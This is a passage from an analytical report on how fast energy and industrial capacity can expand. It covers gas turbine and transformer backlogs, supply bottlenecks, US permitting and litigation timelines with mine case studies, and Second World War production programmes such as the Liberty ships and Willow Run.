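The expansion to 30 gigawatts a year would shorten the mid-2026 buyer's wait by only about five months, and help later buyers more, because most of the extra output comes near the end of the queue. GE Vernova may not have sold much of this extra output yet. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in the summer that the company was "more than halfway" to being fully contracted for 2031. This fits steady output of 24 gigawatts a year, at which a backlog of 116 gigawatts would last until the middle of 2031. With the expansion, the same backlog would run out early that year.

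New contracts seem to have slowed. GE Vernova signed 20 gigawatts in the second quarter. Its backlog grew by only 6 gigawatts in the third, so if it shipped 5, as its target implied, it signed about 11, still roughly twice what it shipped. The backlog had almost doubled in a year, from 62 gigawatts in September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025).

A quick fall in gas turbine lead times is doubtful. Wood Mackenzie forecast in February 2026 that they should start to fall by 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). For that to happen at GE Vernova, the backlog has to grow more slowly than output, which the company plans to raise by about 10 percent a year. But the company's forecast for the end of 2026 implies that the backlog will grow by almost 7 percent in a single quarter.

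Cancellations could shorten the queue much faster than new factories could. Every 24 gigawatts of cancelled reservations would cut the wait by about a year. GE Vernova publishes orders and reservations as one total, so it is unclear how much of the queue customers could still cancel fairly cheaply.

### Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi

Siemens Energy had a gas turbine backlog of 69 gigawatts in August 2026 and expected to deliver 15 to 16 gigawatts that year, according to Jaffe. At that rate, the backlog would take about four and a half years to clear, but Jaffe reports a wait of about three. Customers' preferred dates probably explain some of the gap, because dividing backlog by annual deliveries gives the wait only if every customer wants delivery as soon as possible. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that the company had sold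 its output until fiscal 2028 and that delivery slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. A buyer who takes an open slot in 2029 gets turbines before someone who ordered earlier for 2030.

The 69 gigawatts isn't comparable with GE Vernova's 116 either, because GE Vernova's total includes reservations. Siemens Energy expected its own total of orders and reservations to reach 90 to 100 gigawatts by the end of September 2026.

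Mitsubishi has a smaller backlog but quotes a longer wait. Jaffe gives two figures for the backlog, 32 and 35 gigawatts. Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, says lead times for new installations are five years or more and the company is signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034 (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). If the whole backlog takes five years to clear, output would average about seven gigawatts a year.

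Cavada and Wood Mackenzie both put gas turbine lead times at about two years in 2021 or just after the pandemic, and even those two years included some waiting. If making a turbine takes no longer now, a buyer facing a five-year wait spends at least three of those years in the queue.

The United States receives a small share of the world's gas turbine output, which Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions* estimates at about 10 gigawatts a year. American buyers ordered more than four times that much in 2025 alone. Their orders came to 43.1 gigawatts, according to Bobby Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI).

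### Steel, castings and test bays

A factory's output depends on its slowest step. If a transformer factory has one test bay and each unit occupies it for two weeks, the factory can finish at most 26 units a year. Hiring more winders won't raise that number, but a second bay could double it if the factory has enough winders, steel and copper. Winders are hard to add quickly because they learn much of the work on the job, and Rystad lists skilled labour as a continuing problem despite the new factories.

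Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American maker of grain-oriented electrical steel. American transformer factories rely on its output and on imports. The price of this steel doubled after January 2020, partly because some producers had cut output during the pandemic. The price of copper rose by about half over the same period. Transformer makers can't easily switch to amorphous steel, the main alternative for smaller cores. Schwartz explains that the two steels need different production lines, so makers would need new equipment and would have to redesign thousands of models.

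Smaller parts can also delay a transformer. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports two-year lead times for bushings, the insulated tubes that carry conductors through the wall of the tank. A factory that could build a transformer in ten months would still have to order the bushings more than a year before starting work.

Turbine makers depend on foundries for the blades behind the burner. These blades spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their alloy, so foundries cast them with fine cooling channels and then add a heat-resistant coating. The rotor also needs large forgings, which few presses can make. Noble names castings, factory space, assembly capacity and workers as the limits on output, and warns that adding new casting and coating suppliers too quickly could result in poor-quality, shorter-lived parts. The Vanguard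 USA, summarizing a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and others, says that turbines installed around 2000 now need major overhauls, which use the same suppliers.

Foundries could raise output without new buildings by scrapping fewer castings. If 70 percent of a foundry's blades pass inspection, raising that to 80 percent gives it 14 percent more blades from the same furnaces. Edgar Lara-Curzio, who chaired the workshop behind the Oak Ridge report, lists better yields among the most urgent needs until the industry has more factories. Most of the workshop's organizers were turbine makers, but they had little obvious reason to invent a problem with yields.

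### Why makers expand slowly

Turbine makers have lost money on a boom before. Noble recalls that the collapse in demand after the dot-com era left factories across the industry with too much capacity. In 2018, after another fall in demand, General Electric wrote about $22 billion off the value of its power business. Cavada says that buyers worldwide ordered an average of 30 gigawatts of turbines a year in the decade before COVID-19 and now order more than 100. If makers built enough factories for 110 gigawatts a year and demand went back to 30, almost three-quarters of their capacity would be idle.

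Chopra and Boucher describe the same caution among transformer makers, for whom a new plant can take decades to break even. For example, a $400 million plant that takes three years to build and then earns $40 million a year would pay for itself 13 years after the decision to build, so orders running to 2031 would cover only a small part of the risk.

Manufacturers also profit from scarcity. Schwartz found that margins on power transformers had risen fourfold since 2020 and made up about 20 percent of the price. GE Vernova's operating profit before depreciation and similar items rose from 8.1 to 15.4 percent of revenue in a year because of higher prices, greater volume and better productivity, according to Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (2026). A manufacturer that expands faster than its rivals may sell more units but earn less on each.

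A shortage of cash does not explain the slow pace. GE Vernova returned $5.7 billion to shareholders in the first nine months of 2026, and in October its board doubled the share buy-back programme to $20 billion. By comparison, the transformer makers that POWER Magazine covers had together committed nearly $2 billion to new or expanded capacity since 2023.

Makers have more reason to doubt the demand. Wood Mackenzie counts about 600 gigawatts of planned American data centres that are still looking for power, the American Public Power Association reports. Projects with signed construction or supply agreements come to only 183 gigawatts, according to T&D World's *Data Centers Project to Pump $65B into Electrical Equipment Market Despite Challenges*. EPRI declines to estimate the turbine shortage because it often can't tell whether an order is for a definite plant or just a precaution. Apparent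 demand also counts a developer twice if it reserves production slots with two makers and keeps only one.

Reservations partly protect the makers because customers pay for them. *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı (2026)*, a Turkish report on Siemens Energy's results, attributes part of the rise in the company's cash flow to customer advances and capacity reservations. The company aims to turn reservations into firm orders within six to 12 months on average. But a deposit on one turbine covers only a small part of the cost of a factory that needs decades of orders.

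The makers' plans reflect these doubts. Moses Sutton, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, expects GE Vernova's move to 30 gigawatts to depend on firmer future orders. Mitsubishi is doubling its capacity from the 2024 level but does not want to book twice as many orders immediately. Christian Bruch, who runs Siemens Energy, wants to grow steadily to avoid restructuring later, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Extremer Gewinnsprung bei Siemens Energy* (2026). cash.ch's *Siemens Energy will Tempo nach Rekordjahr hoch halten* (2026) reports that investors' fears of stricter AI regulation in the United States had pulled down Siemens Energy's shares.

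### The new factories

Transformer makers are expanding anyway. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a plant in South Boston, Virginia. POWER Magazine expects it to be the country's largest plant for large power transformers by 2028. The company announced the plant in September 2025, which allows roughly two and a half to three years from announcement, similar to other large factories. Siemens Energy expects to start making large transformers in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027, and Eaton plans to open a $340 million plant in South Carolina the same year.

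Expanding an existing factory costs less than building a new one. Virginia Transformer is spending $40 million to raise output at its Georgia site by 70 percent, and Hitachi Energy is spending 270 million Canadian dollars to nearly triple production of large transformers at Varennes in Quebec.

A factory can open before it is ready to supply the hardest parts. Trench, a maker of bushings and coils, has already opened a plant in Charlotte but will not start making 765-kilovolt equipment there until late 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B, Raises 2026 Guidance* (2026). GE Vernova has agreed to buy Trench for $9 billion, which would give it more control over its supply of bushings but would not by itself increase production.

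Power Peak Digest reports that transformer makers worldwide could produce 4,700 gigavolt-amperes a year in 2025 (a gigavolt-ampere is roughly a gigawatt of transformer capacity). They added about 90 gigavolt-amperes of annual capacity that year and plan to add nearly 200 in 2026. By 2028, their capacity should be a little over 10 percent higher than in 2025, which is growth of between 3 and 4 percent a year. Rystad expects investment in transmission grids to grow faster, by 6 percent a year.

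Rystad nevertheless thinks that waits could begin to ease within 12 months, partly because buyers are using more of the spare capacity in Turkey, China, South Korea and India. This is plausible, since an existing factory can take an order immediately, but tariffs and rules against Chinese components limit how much American buyers can benefit. European demand is also set to grow. *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction* (Chen, 2026) reports that European grid operators plan to add 2,820 power transformers by 2035, with the sharpest rise in equipment demand between 2028 and 2032.

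Turbine capacity is growing faster. GE Vernova plans to expand from 20 to 30 gigawatts a year between 2026 and 2030, about 11 percent growth a year, which would double output in roughly seven years. The company has hired hundreds of factory workers and added hundreds of machines, according to Utility Dive (2025). Siemens Energy has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans to add another 15.

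### Paying for an earlier place

Buyers can pay to move up the queue. Siemens Energy says customers will pay a premium for faster delivery because speed is "currently more critical than efficiency", S&P Global reports. Some developers buy production slots at a premium before choosing a site, according to pv magazine. Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft, Global Data Center Hub reports.

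Paying to move up the queue doesn't make the factory produce more. Suppose a factory makes 24 gigawatts of turbines a year and has 116 gigawatts on order, and the last buyer in the queue, who wants 2.4 gigawatts, pays to go first. That buyer receives the turbines about 4.7 years sooner. Everyone else waits about five weeks longer, because the 2.4 gigawatts occupy the factory for a tenth of a year. The buyer's gain (2.4 gigawatts × 4.73 years) equals the other buyers' combined loss (113.6 gigawatts × 0.1 years), at about 11.4 gigawatt-years each.

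A single company with a large budget may find the price worth paying. But a state or firm that wanted 48 gigawatts would delay every buyer it overtook by two years, and some of those buyers might be supplying the materials or power for its own expansion. This displacement seems to have begun. Bruch says heavy demand from data centres and the United States has led many other turbine buyers to put off their decisions.

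A buyer can raise output by spending money to remove the maker's risk. It could commit to buying a fixed number of transformers every year until 2040, or pay for the factory outright, and do the same for the foundries and steel mills that supply it. Trench already has framework agreements that run into the next decade. The new plant would still have to be built and its workers trained, so a buyer who started today would get little extra equipment before 2029.

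### Smaller, older and more standard equipment

Smaller turbines are the closest substitute for large ones. Noble puts the wait for them at 18 to 36 months, compared with more than five years for large units. A developer who needs 500 megawatts could buy ten 50-megawatt turbines instead of one or two large ones, but they would burn more fuel per unit of electricity. Many buyers are already choosing smaller machines. Worldwide orders for turbines of all sizes rose from 399 in 2024 to 846 in 2025, and 70 percent of those sold in 2025 were under 100 megawatts. If enough buyers switch, the wait for small turbines will lengthen too, especially where they need the same castings and coatings as large ones.

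Gas-fired piston engines and fuel cells are made in different factories from gas turbines, so they avoid some of these shortages. Their small size lets an owner start with a few and add more, but it also makes it hard for them to replace turbines fully. Matching the 24 gigawatts a year that GE Vernova plans would take 2,400 engines of 10 megawatts each every year. An engine maker that received even a fraction of those orders would soon have a backlog too.

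Refurbished equipment can arrive sooner because most of the metal already exists. pv magazine reports that some developers are repairing old transformers to use until new ones arrive, and Chopra and Boucher mention new investment in repair and recycling. Supply is limited to units retired in good enough condition, and owners are keeping more of their old equipment while replacements are scarce.

If several utilities accepted the same standard design for a large transformer, a maker could build it before anyone ordered it, and a buyer whose project fell through could pass it to another. Makers would also spend less time on engineering and could train winders on repeated work. Schwartz describes utilities that, without full standardization, reserve capacity years ahead with only the main ratings, then settle the details 16 weeks before production starts. This lets the buyer join the factory's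 queue before finishing the design, though it doesn't shorten the queue.

Solar farms and batteries avoid the queue for gas turbines and are quick to build, but large ones still need transformers to connect to the grid. American demand for generator step-up transformers rose by 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, more than for any other type of transformer. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* attributes this rise to the growth of renewable power.

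## Permitting records and what faster approval would save

A developer that has reserved a turbine or a transformer still needs permission to build. American federal agencies took a median of 2.2 years to complete the environmental impact statements they finished in 2024. Faster approval would not speed up every project by that much, because an impact statement is only one part of the approval process and developers can do other work while they wait.

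### What approval involves

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a project before they approve or fund it. The law applies only if a project receives federal money, is on federal land or otherwise needs a federal agency's approval (Bennon and Wilson 2023, *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*). A factory on private land may therefore need no NEPA review.

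The depth of the review depends on the likely harm. Routine actions qualify for a categorical exclusion, which takes days or weeks. If the effects are uncertain or probably minor, the agency writes an environmental assessment and has a year to finish it. A project with significant effects needs a full impact statement, which the agency must by law finish within two years, or three in extraordinarily complex cases, according to Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026).

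To prepare an impact statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent, then a draft, a final version and a record of decision. The owner also needs permits under federal laws on air, water and endangered species, as well as state and local approvals. Opponents can then sue, and a judge can halt the project until the agency corrects flaws in its study.

Before the notice of intent for a mine on federal land, the owner has to submit a detailed plan of operations, and agencies have to accept it as complete. Bonakdarpour and colleagues report that this often takes years.

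In the European Union, the developer writes the environmental report and the authorities assess it. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 limits permitting for projects designated as strategic to 27 months for a mine and 15 months for a processing or recycling plant. These limits exclude the time the developer spends writing the report, so they aren't directly comparable with the American two-year limit.

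Michigan can be faster than either. It approved the Eagle mine about a year after the feasibility studies ended, under Part 632, a single state law for metal mines.

### How long impact statements take

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office responsible for NEPA, tracks how long agencies take to complete environmental impact statements. Its newest edition, *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), covers 1,903 statements. The median time from notice of intent to final statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, when agencies finished 41 percent of statements within two years. Over the whole period, 118 statements took a year or less and 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

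The decline is encouraging but hard to interpret. The council groups statements by the year agencies finished them, as S&P Global does with mines, and leaves out those that agencies withdrew. Slow reviews that are still under way don't appear, though the council recommends a statistical method that would include them. The council also doesn't adjust for pauses, some of which the applicant caused. An agency can also shorten the measured time, which starts at the notice of intent, by doing more of the work before it publishes the notice.

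Data on the shorter reviews are worse. The council cites an average of 9.6 months for the US Department of Transportation's environmental assessments, but this covers only those the department started and finished between 2021 and 2023. This sample is also truncated, because it excludes any assessment that took more than three years.

### How often opponents sue, and for how long

Estimates of how often opponents sue over a federal decision under NEPA range from one in 450 to more than one in four. John Ruple and Kayla Race, whose work Bennon and Wilson review, got the low figure by dividing the number of lawsuits by all NEPA decisions, about 99 percent of which are categorical exclusions for minor actions. The higher figure is the relevant one for anyone planning a large project. It comes from Bennon and Wilson, who followed 355 large energy and transport projects with impact statements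 finished between 2010 and 2018 and found lawsuits against 28 percent.

| Sector (number of projects) | Average length of NEPA review, years | Share that opponents sued over |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farms (22) | 2.4 | 64% |
| Wind farms (13) | 3.6 | 38% |
| Transmission lines (42) | 3.8 | 31% |
| Mines other than coal and gas (4) | 4.6 | 25% |
| New highways (31) | 9.6 | 26% |

Solar farms had much shorter reviews than highways but faced far more lawsuits. Bennon and Wilson suggest that private developers would rather risk a lawsuit than wait because they have money at stake, while public agencies keep revising their studies so they will hold up in court. Ruple and Race found a similar pattern across federal agencies. The sectors differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that shorter reviews lead to more lawsuits, but it is a reason to expect that lawsuits would offset some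 of the time saved by quicker reviews.

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports permitting reform, examined more than 1,400 court cases in *The Procedural Hangover*. The median time in court was one year and seven months, and 7 percent of projects spent more than six years there. Judges ordered the permitting agency to redo or revise its work in only 26 percent of rulings. For energy projects, the median time from the agency's final approval to the last court decision was three years.

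The environmental law blog Legal Planet has criticized the methods behind these figures. It pointed out that the institute's 2024 study used only appeals court decisions, which left out cases that ended sooner. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) says that the newer study is better but still has many of the same problems, and that its conclusions don't account for them.

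A lawsuit doesn't necessarily delay a project, because the owner can usually keep building unless a judge issues an injunction. In government surveys for 2001 to 2013, which Bennon and Wilson cite, agencies reported an average of 115 NEPA lawsuits and 32 injunctions a year, or about 28 injunctions for every 100 lawsuits. Suppose opponents sue over 31 percent of transmission lines and each case lasts three years. The average line would lose 11 months if every lawsuit stopped work until it ended, but three months if only 28 percent did. The true figure is probably in between, since lenders may hold back money during a lawsuit even when no judge has stopped the work.

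### Resolution

Prospectors found the Resolution copper deposit in Arizona in 1995. Apache people have used Oak Flat, the federal land above it, for ceremonies and prayer for centuries, according to WTOP News' *Apache women seek court intervention as federal land is turned over* (2026). The mine would eventually leave a crater there about 1,000 feet deep and nearly two miles across, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *9th Circuit rejects Oak Flat rehearing*.

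In 2014 Congress ordered the US Forest Service to give Oak Flat to Resolution Copper, a joint venture of Rio Tinto and BHP, in exchange for other land. The Forest Service had to transfer the land within 60 days after publishing a final impact statement, according to a ruling reproduced in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lopez v. U.S* (2026). It published the statement on 15 January 2021, five days before Joe Biden became president. On 1 March, two weeks before the transfer deadline, the Department of Agriculture told the Forest Service to withdraw the statement for further review and consultation with tribes, according to the U.S. Forest Service's project website (2026).

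The new final statement did not appear until 20 June 2025, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Resolution Copper Updates* (2026). That summer an appeals court blocked the transfer with an emergency injunction. On 13 March 2026 the court lifted the injunction, and the government transferred the land the same day. The Forest Service signed the record of decision three days later. (Manalo's March 2026 date for the final statement's approval is actually the date of this record.) The Supreme Court then rejected an emergency appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Denies Bid to Stop Copper Mine Land Transfer* (2026), and on 29 September the appeals court refused to rehear the case.

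The withdrawal, the second review and the injunction together delayed the transfer by five years, and probably delayed the mine by most of that time. Once it owned the land, Rio Tinto began a $500 million programme to drill parts of the ore body it couldn't reach before, and it needs the results to set a construction schedule, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *US appeals court declines to revisit Oak Flat land transfer* (2026).

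Permitting accounts for less of the 19 years between the discovery and the 2014 law, when the company also had to explore a deposit a kilometre underground. The mine may face further delays. Hanson (2026), in *Apache Tribe Continues Battle Against Oak Flat Mine Project*, reports that in July 2026 it still lacked state permits for air, water and mining waste, and that the San Carlos Apache Tribe filed another complaint in December.

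### Loma Larga

Ecuador took years to approve the Loma Larga gold project and then quickly changed its mind. The Canadian company DPM Metals bought the project in 2021 and planned to invest $419 million. In February of that year, about 80 percent of voters in the nearby city of Cuenca had backed a ban on medium and large mines in the areas that supply its water, according to The Deep Dive's *Why Did Ecuador Revoke DPM’s Loma Larga License?*

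The national government nevertheless issued an environmental licence in June 2025. It suspended work in August, tens of thousands of people marched against the mine in September, and the government revoked the licence in early October. The environment ministry cited technical reports from the local authorities responsible for drinking water and irrigation (Valencia, *Ecuador revokes environmental license for Canada's DPM to develop gold project*, 2025). DPM replied that studies by independent experts, regulators and the company had consistently found no harm to the water supply (Mining Weekly, *DPM mulls options after Loma Larga enviro licence is revoked*, 2025).

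A faster permit would have helped Resolution but not Loma Larga, where the licence lasted four months. A state that expects delays can start its projects earlier, but if it expects governments to revoke one licence in five, it has to start ten projects to finish eight. Faster permitting may even make revocations more likely if officials grant a licence before settling a dispute with the people who live nearby.

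### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The United States has changed almost every part of its environmental review process since the start of 2025. That April, the Interior Department announced emergency procedures meant to let it complete an impact statement for some energy and mining projects in about 28 days. In May, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway in Utah. Agencies now have to study only effects that are directly foreseeable and closely connected to a project, according to ENR's *Trump White House Rules to Implement NEPA Reviews Are Officially Rescinded* (2026). In January 2026, the Council on Environmental Quality finished removing its government-wide rules, which left each agency to follow its own procedures, according to Pillsbury (2026).

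It is too early to measure the results. The council's data end in December 2024, before any of these changes, and most of the statements in them predate even the two-year limit Congress set in 2023. The EU's deadlines are also untested. The European Commission chose its first strategic projects in March 2025, so a mine that applied for permits then would not reach the 27-month limit until June 2027.

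La Nación's *Feds approved an Elko gold mine before Nevada finished its review* describes an early US case, the South Railroad gold mine in Nevada. Under rules that the Interior Department rewrote in July 2025, the public could comment only at the start, in September 2025, and not on a draft. The Bureau of Land Management published the final impact statement and its approval together on 14 August 2026, about 11 months after the comment period. That is less than half the 2024 median.

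The mine's owner, Equinox Gold, has started some construction. But Nevada had not finished its review of the mine's effects on water, and on 30 November three groups sued to stop the work, arguing that the government had shut the public out. If they win, the faster review may save little time. We also can't tell from a single priority project how the rules will work for others.

### If approval took one month

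If every federal, state and local agency decided within a month of receiving an application, the owner would still have to design the project, secure the land and raise the money. If approval now takes P years and the other work that can go on at the same time takes W years, construction starts after whichever is longer. One-month approval would therefore save P − W years if P is greater than W, and no time otherwise.

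For a mine on federal land, Bonakdarpour and colleagues cite a government estimate of about four years for the impact statement. The owner's other work takes roughly 1.5 years, based on the average time between the end of feasibility studies and the decision to build. Approval within one month would save 2.5 years, because the owner's work would still take 1.5 years. If the owner applied a year before finishing the studies, the saving would fall to 1.5 years, because finishing the studies would still take that year. If agencies now spend two years accepting the plan of operations, and the one-month limit covered that step too, the saving would rise by two years.

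Transmission lines averaged 3.8 years in review. No good average exists for how long it takes to design a line and obtain rights to the whole route, so the table assumes two to three years. Factory planning averages about 18 months, which already includes any wait for permits. If design and site work alone need 12 of those months, one-month approval would save six months.

| Project | Wait before construction now | Other work still needed | Saved by one-month approval |
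|---|---|---|---|
| Mine on US federal land | 4 years | 1.5–2.5 years | 1.5–2.5 years |
| Transmission line | 3.8 years | 2–3 years | 0.8–1.8 years |
| Large factory | 1.5 years | 1–1.5 years | 0–0.5 years |

Ending lawsuits would save the average transmission line another three to 11 months, according to the earlier estimate. The Resolution copper mine would have saved much more time than the typical mine would, at least the five years between its first final environmental impact statement and the land transfer.

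Long waits for equipment can cancel these savings. A factory that takes 46 months to plan and build saves no time from faster approval if its transformer takes four years to arrive. If a gas plant's turbines take five years to arrive and its owner is willing to order them before getting a permit, one-month approval wouldn't open the plant any sooner. It would help the owner mainly by removing the risk of paying for turbines it can't use.

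Faster permitting would give an industry a one-time increase in approvals. If ten mines a year enter a four-year review, 40 are under review at any time. Cutting the review to one month would release those 40 over a short period, and approvals would then return to ten a year unless more companies applied. The released projects would also compete for the same crews and transformers.

### Is permitting the main cause of delay?

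Those who blame permitting can object that this calculation includes only proposed projects. A company may never look for ore in a country where it doubts it could mine what it finds. Over 15 years, exploration budgets were 81 percent higher in Canada and 57 percent higher in Australia than in the United States, although the three countries have known metal of similar value in the ground. Bonakdarpour and colleagues suggest that uncertainty and the risk of lawsuits may explain the gap. Institute for Progress' *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* adds that political appointees can stall a project for years by shelving the review or asking for more study, without formally refusing the project.

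This argument is stronger about uncertainty than about speed. In the same S&P Global study, Canadian mines take 27 years on average, almost as long as American ones, yet Canada has the largest exploration budgets of the three countries. Bonakdarpour and colleagues note that Canadian mines reliably reach production. Companies may tolerate a long wait if they are fairly sure of the outcome.

Manalo names permitting problems as the primary cause of delay for mines due to open from 2026 onward, some of which are as much as five years behind schedule. But these are mines that companies still want to build. Many other projects stopped earlier because of low prices, poor ore or an owner that couldn't raise the money, so they aren't counted as permitting delays.

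The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental regulation, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay over a project's whole life. Bennon and Wilson's data partly support this. All 355 of their projects had a final impact statement by mid-2018, yet by autumn 2022 only 47 percent were complete. Another 24 percent were under construction, 16 percent had not started and 14 percent had been dropped. Some of the unbuilt projects were probably waiting for other permits or a court ruling, so permitting may still explain part of the delay. The Eagle mine, which opened seven years after Michigan approved it, is a clearer example of delay after review.

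On this evidence, permitting is one of several causes of delay for the average project, and the main one for some large mines and power lines on federal land. It would matter more in a well-funded expansion, because a buyer with unlimited money could remove the waits for finance and for better prices, which would shrink W in the calculation above. If the remaining work on a mine took only six months, one-month approval would save 3.5 years instead of 1.5 to 2.5.

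Review also has benefits that a lead time doesn't measure. The area around Loma Larga is one of Cuenca's main sources of water, and a mistake there could affect the whole city. At Oak Flat, the judges who allowed the transfer accepted that it would lead to the destruction of sacred sites. Judge Susan Graber, writing for ten of the 11 dissenters who wanted to rehear the case, warned of "the irreversible desecration of a place, of a religion, and of a people". Delay postpones the income from the copper, which stays in the ground, but nobody can restore Oak Flat after the ground collapses. Bennon and Wilson criticize the delays but think NEPA has probably benefited the environment overall, though they don't believe anyone can measure by how much.

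Agencies could shorten part of the wait without studying projects less. The rules long required only a 30-day wait between a final impact statement and the record of decision, but the median gap was 2.8 months. State and federal agencies could also review a mine's effects on water at the same time, using the same data. Such changes would save most projects months rather than years, because the longest waits come from disputes over whether to build at all.

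## Crash programmes and unusually fast builds

A rich buyer can pay for an earlier place in a queue, and a government can speed up its own permits. A government at war can also pay for factories outright, stop civilian production and give its own orders first claim on materials. The American mobilization of 1940 to 1945 is therefore the closest thing to an experiment on how fast industry can expand when money and authority are no longer scarce. It is an imperfect one because the country began with idle factories and workers, and some of the expansion started well before Pearl Harbor.

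### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a standard cargo ship, and sixteen American yards delivered 2,580 of them in four years. In the First World War, West Coast yards took an average of 309 days from laying a ship's keel to delivering it, according to Time magazine, while the standard for a Liberty ship was 105 days. The table gives the times in days at the four largest yards, from Thompson (1997), a draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn*.

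| Yard | First ship | Last ship | Fastest ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 273 | 48 | 31 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 159 | 27 | 25 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 244 | 40 | 28 |
| Oregon | 253 | 25 | 20 |

(Richmond also built one ship in seven days as a publicity stunt.)

The first ships were slow partly because crews started them before the yards were finished. Work on the Calship yard began in January 1941, and crews laid the first keel in May without most of the cranes and workshops they would later use. They delivered the ship in February 1942. The 21st ship, begun in January 1942, took only 119 days. If Calship had waited until then to start its first ship, and had built it as quickly as the 21st, it would have delivered it in late May. Building the yard and the ships at the same time therefore brought the first delivery forward by about three months and let crews start 20 ships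 in the meantime. But it also took more labour, with the first ship requiring 1.7 million hours of work, compared with 475,000 for the last.

Once the yards were complete, crews built large sections in workshops and lifted them onto the hull by crane. This shortened the time each ship spent on a way, the sloping berth where workers assemble the hull. The ways limited how many ships a yard could build, so freeing them sooner raised its output. A yard with 16 ways launches about 49 ships a year if each ship occupies a way for 120 days, and about 195 if each takes 30 days.

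Economists long attributed the falling labour hours to learning by doing, but Thompson found another explanation in the yard's records. The first two rounds of investment at Calship were only a third of what the government eventually authorized, and the rest paid for bigger cranes, more workshops and automatic welding. In his draft, this equipment and a few smaller factors explain almost all of the fall in hours. The published version, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn* (Thompson, 2001), says only that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new data on equipment.

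How fast a new crash programme can build at first depends on whether past gains in speed came from learning or from equipment. If they came from learning, the first ships or factories will be slow whatever the budget, because a buyer can't purchase experience in advance. If they came from equipment, a buyer can avoid some of the slow early period by fully equipping the yard at the start, though the cranes still have to be made and installed.

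Speed also reduced quality. In January 1943 the tanker Schenectady, one day old, split in two at its dock in calm water. By the end of the war, more than 15 percent of the Liberty fleet had suffered serious fractures. Some welders on bonus pay had filled joints with loose pieces of metal and welded over the top. The agency that coordinated safety inspections had told yards in early 1942 that finishing ships early mattered more than full durability.

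Thompson estimates that the probability of a Calship-built ship cracking rose from almost zero to a third as direct labour per ship fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000. Design changes in the spring of 1943 then cut the probability to about a tenth at the same labour hours. Even before those changes, accepting more cracks to save labour may have been worthwhile for a country that was losing ships to submarines. Thompson assumes that a serious fracture took a ship out of service for two months and required 150,000 hours of repairs, far less than the labour saved on each ship. Thompson also finds that lower quality explains only a small part of the productivity gain.

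### Willow Run and the aircraft factories

The Ford Motor Company broke ground for its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, on 18 April 1941, according to the Ann Arbor District Library. The government paid for the plant, which was to make B-24 bombers on an assembly line. Ford delivered its first complete bomber in September 1942, 17 months after ground-breaking. A year later, output was so far behind schedule that air force officials suggested a government takeover, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

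Ford delivered about 1,300 complete B-24s by the end of 1943 and nearly 5,500 over the next 18 months. The official history puts peak monthly production at 428 in August 1944, while The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* puts it at 453 in April 1944. The plant therefore took three years or more from ground-breaking to reach full-speed production.

Tooling and design changes were a bigger problem for Ford than the building. A B-24 had more than a million parts, and Ford needed over 30,000 metal dies to stamp them. Car makers could spread the cost of dies over a model that stayed the same for a year, but the air force kept changing its bombers, including the B-24, as it learned from combat.

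Averages for the whole industry are more useful than the best-known case, Willow Run, and the official history gives them for plants that supplied the army's air forces.

| Project | Average months to full operation |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 (18 to the first acceptable plane) |
| Switching a working plant to another type of aircraft | 28 |
| New engine plant | 23 |
| Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 |
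| Expanding a working plant | 21 |

Willow Run's first 17 months were about average, so most of its extra delay came during the ramp-up. For engines, converting a factory took as long as building a new one because the special machinery took about as long to make as a new building took to build.

A large American factory today takes about 28 months to build and perhaps another one or two years to reach full output, or 40 to 52 months in total. The wartime aircraft assembly plants took 31 months. Aircraft plants and modern factories are too different for an exact comparison, but the figures suggest that urgency and government money cut the time by roughly a fifth to two-fifths.

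The averages also leave out delays before construction. In the summer of 1940, manufacturers refused contracts that capped their profits at 8 percent and made them bear the risk of being left with surplus factories. Seven weeks after Congress had funded 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. Congress changed the terms in October. By the attack on Pearl Harbor, 18 months after the expansion began, none of the new plants designed for combat aircraft had produced a plane.

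Existing factories supplied most of the early output. The industry made fewer than 4,000 planes in 1938, mostly on a single shift, and officials thought the same plants could make 15,000 a year if necessary. British and French orders had paid for new floor space and roughly quadrupled engine capacity before the main American programme began. According to the official history, these orders brought peak production forward by as much as a year.

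### Synthetic rubber

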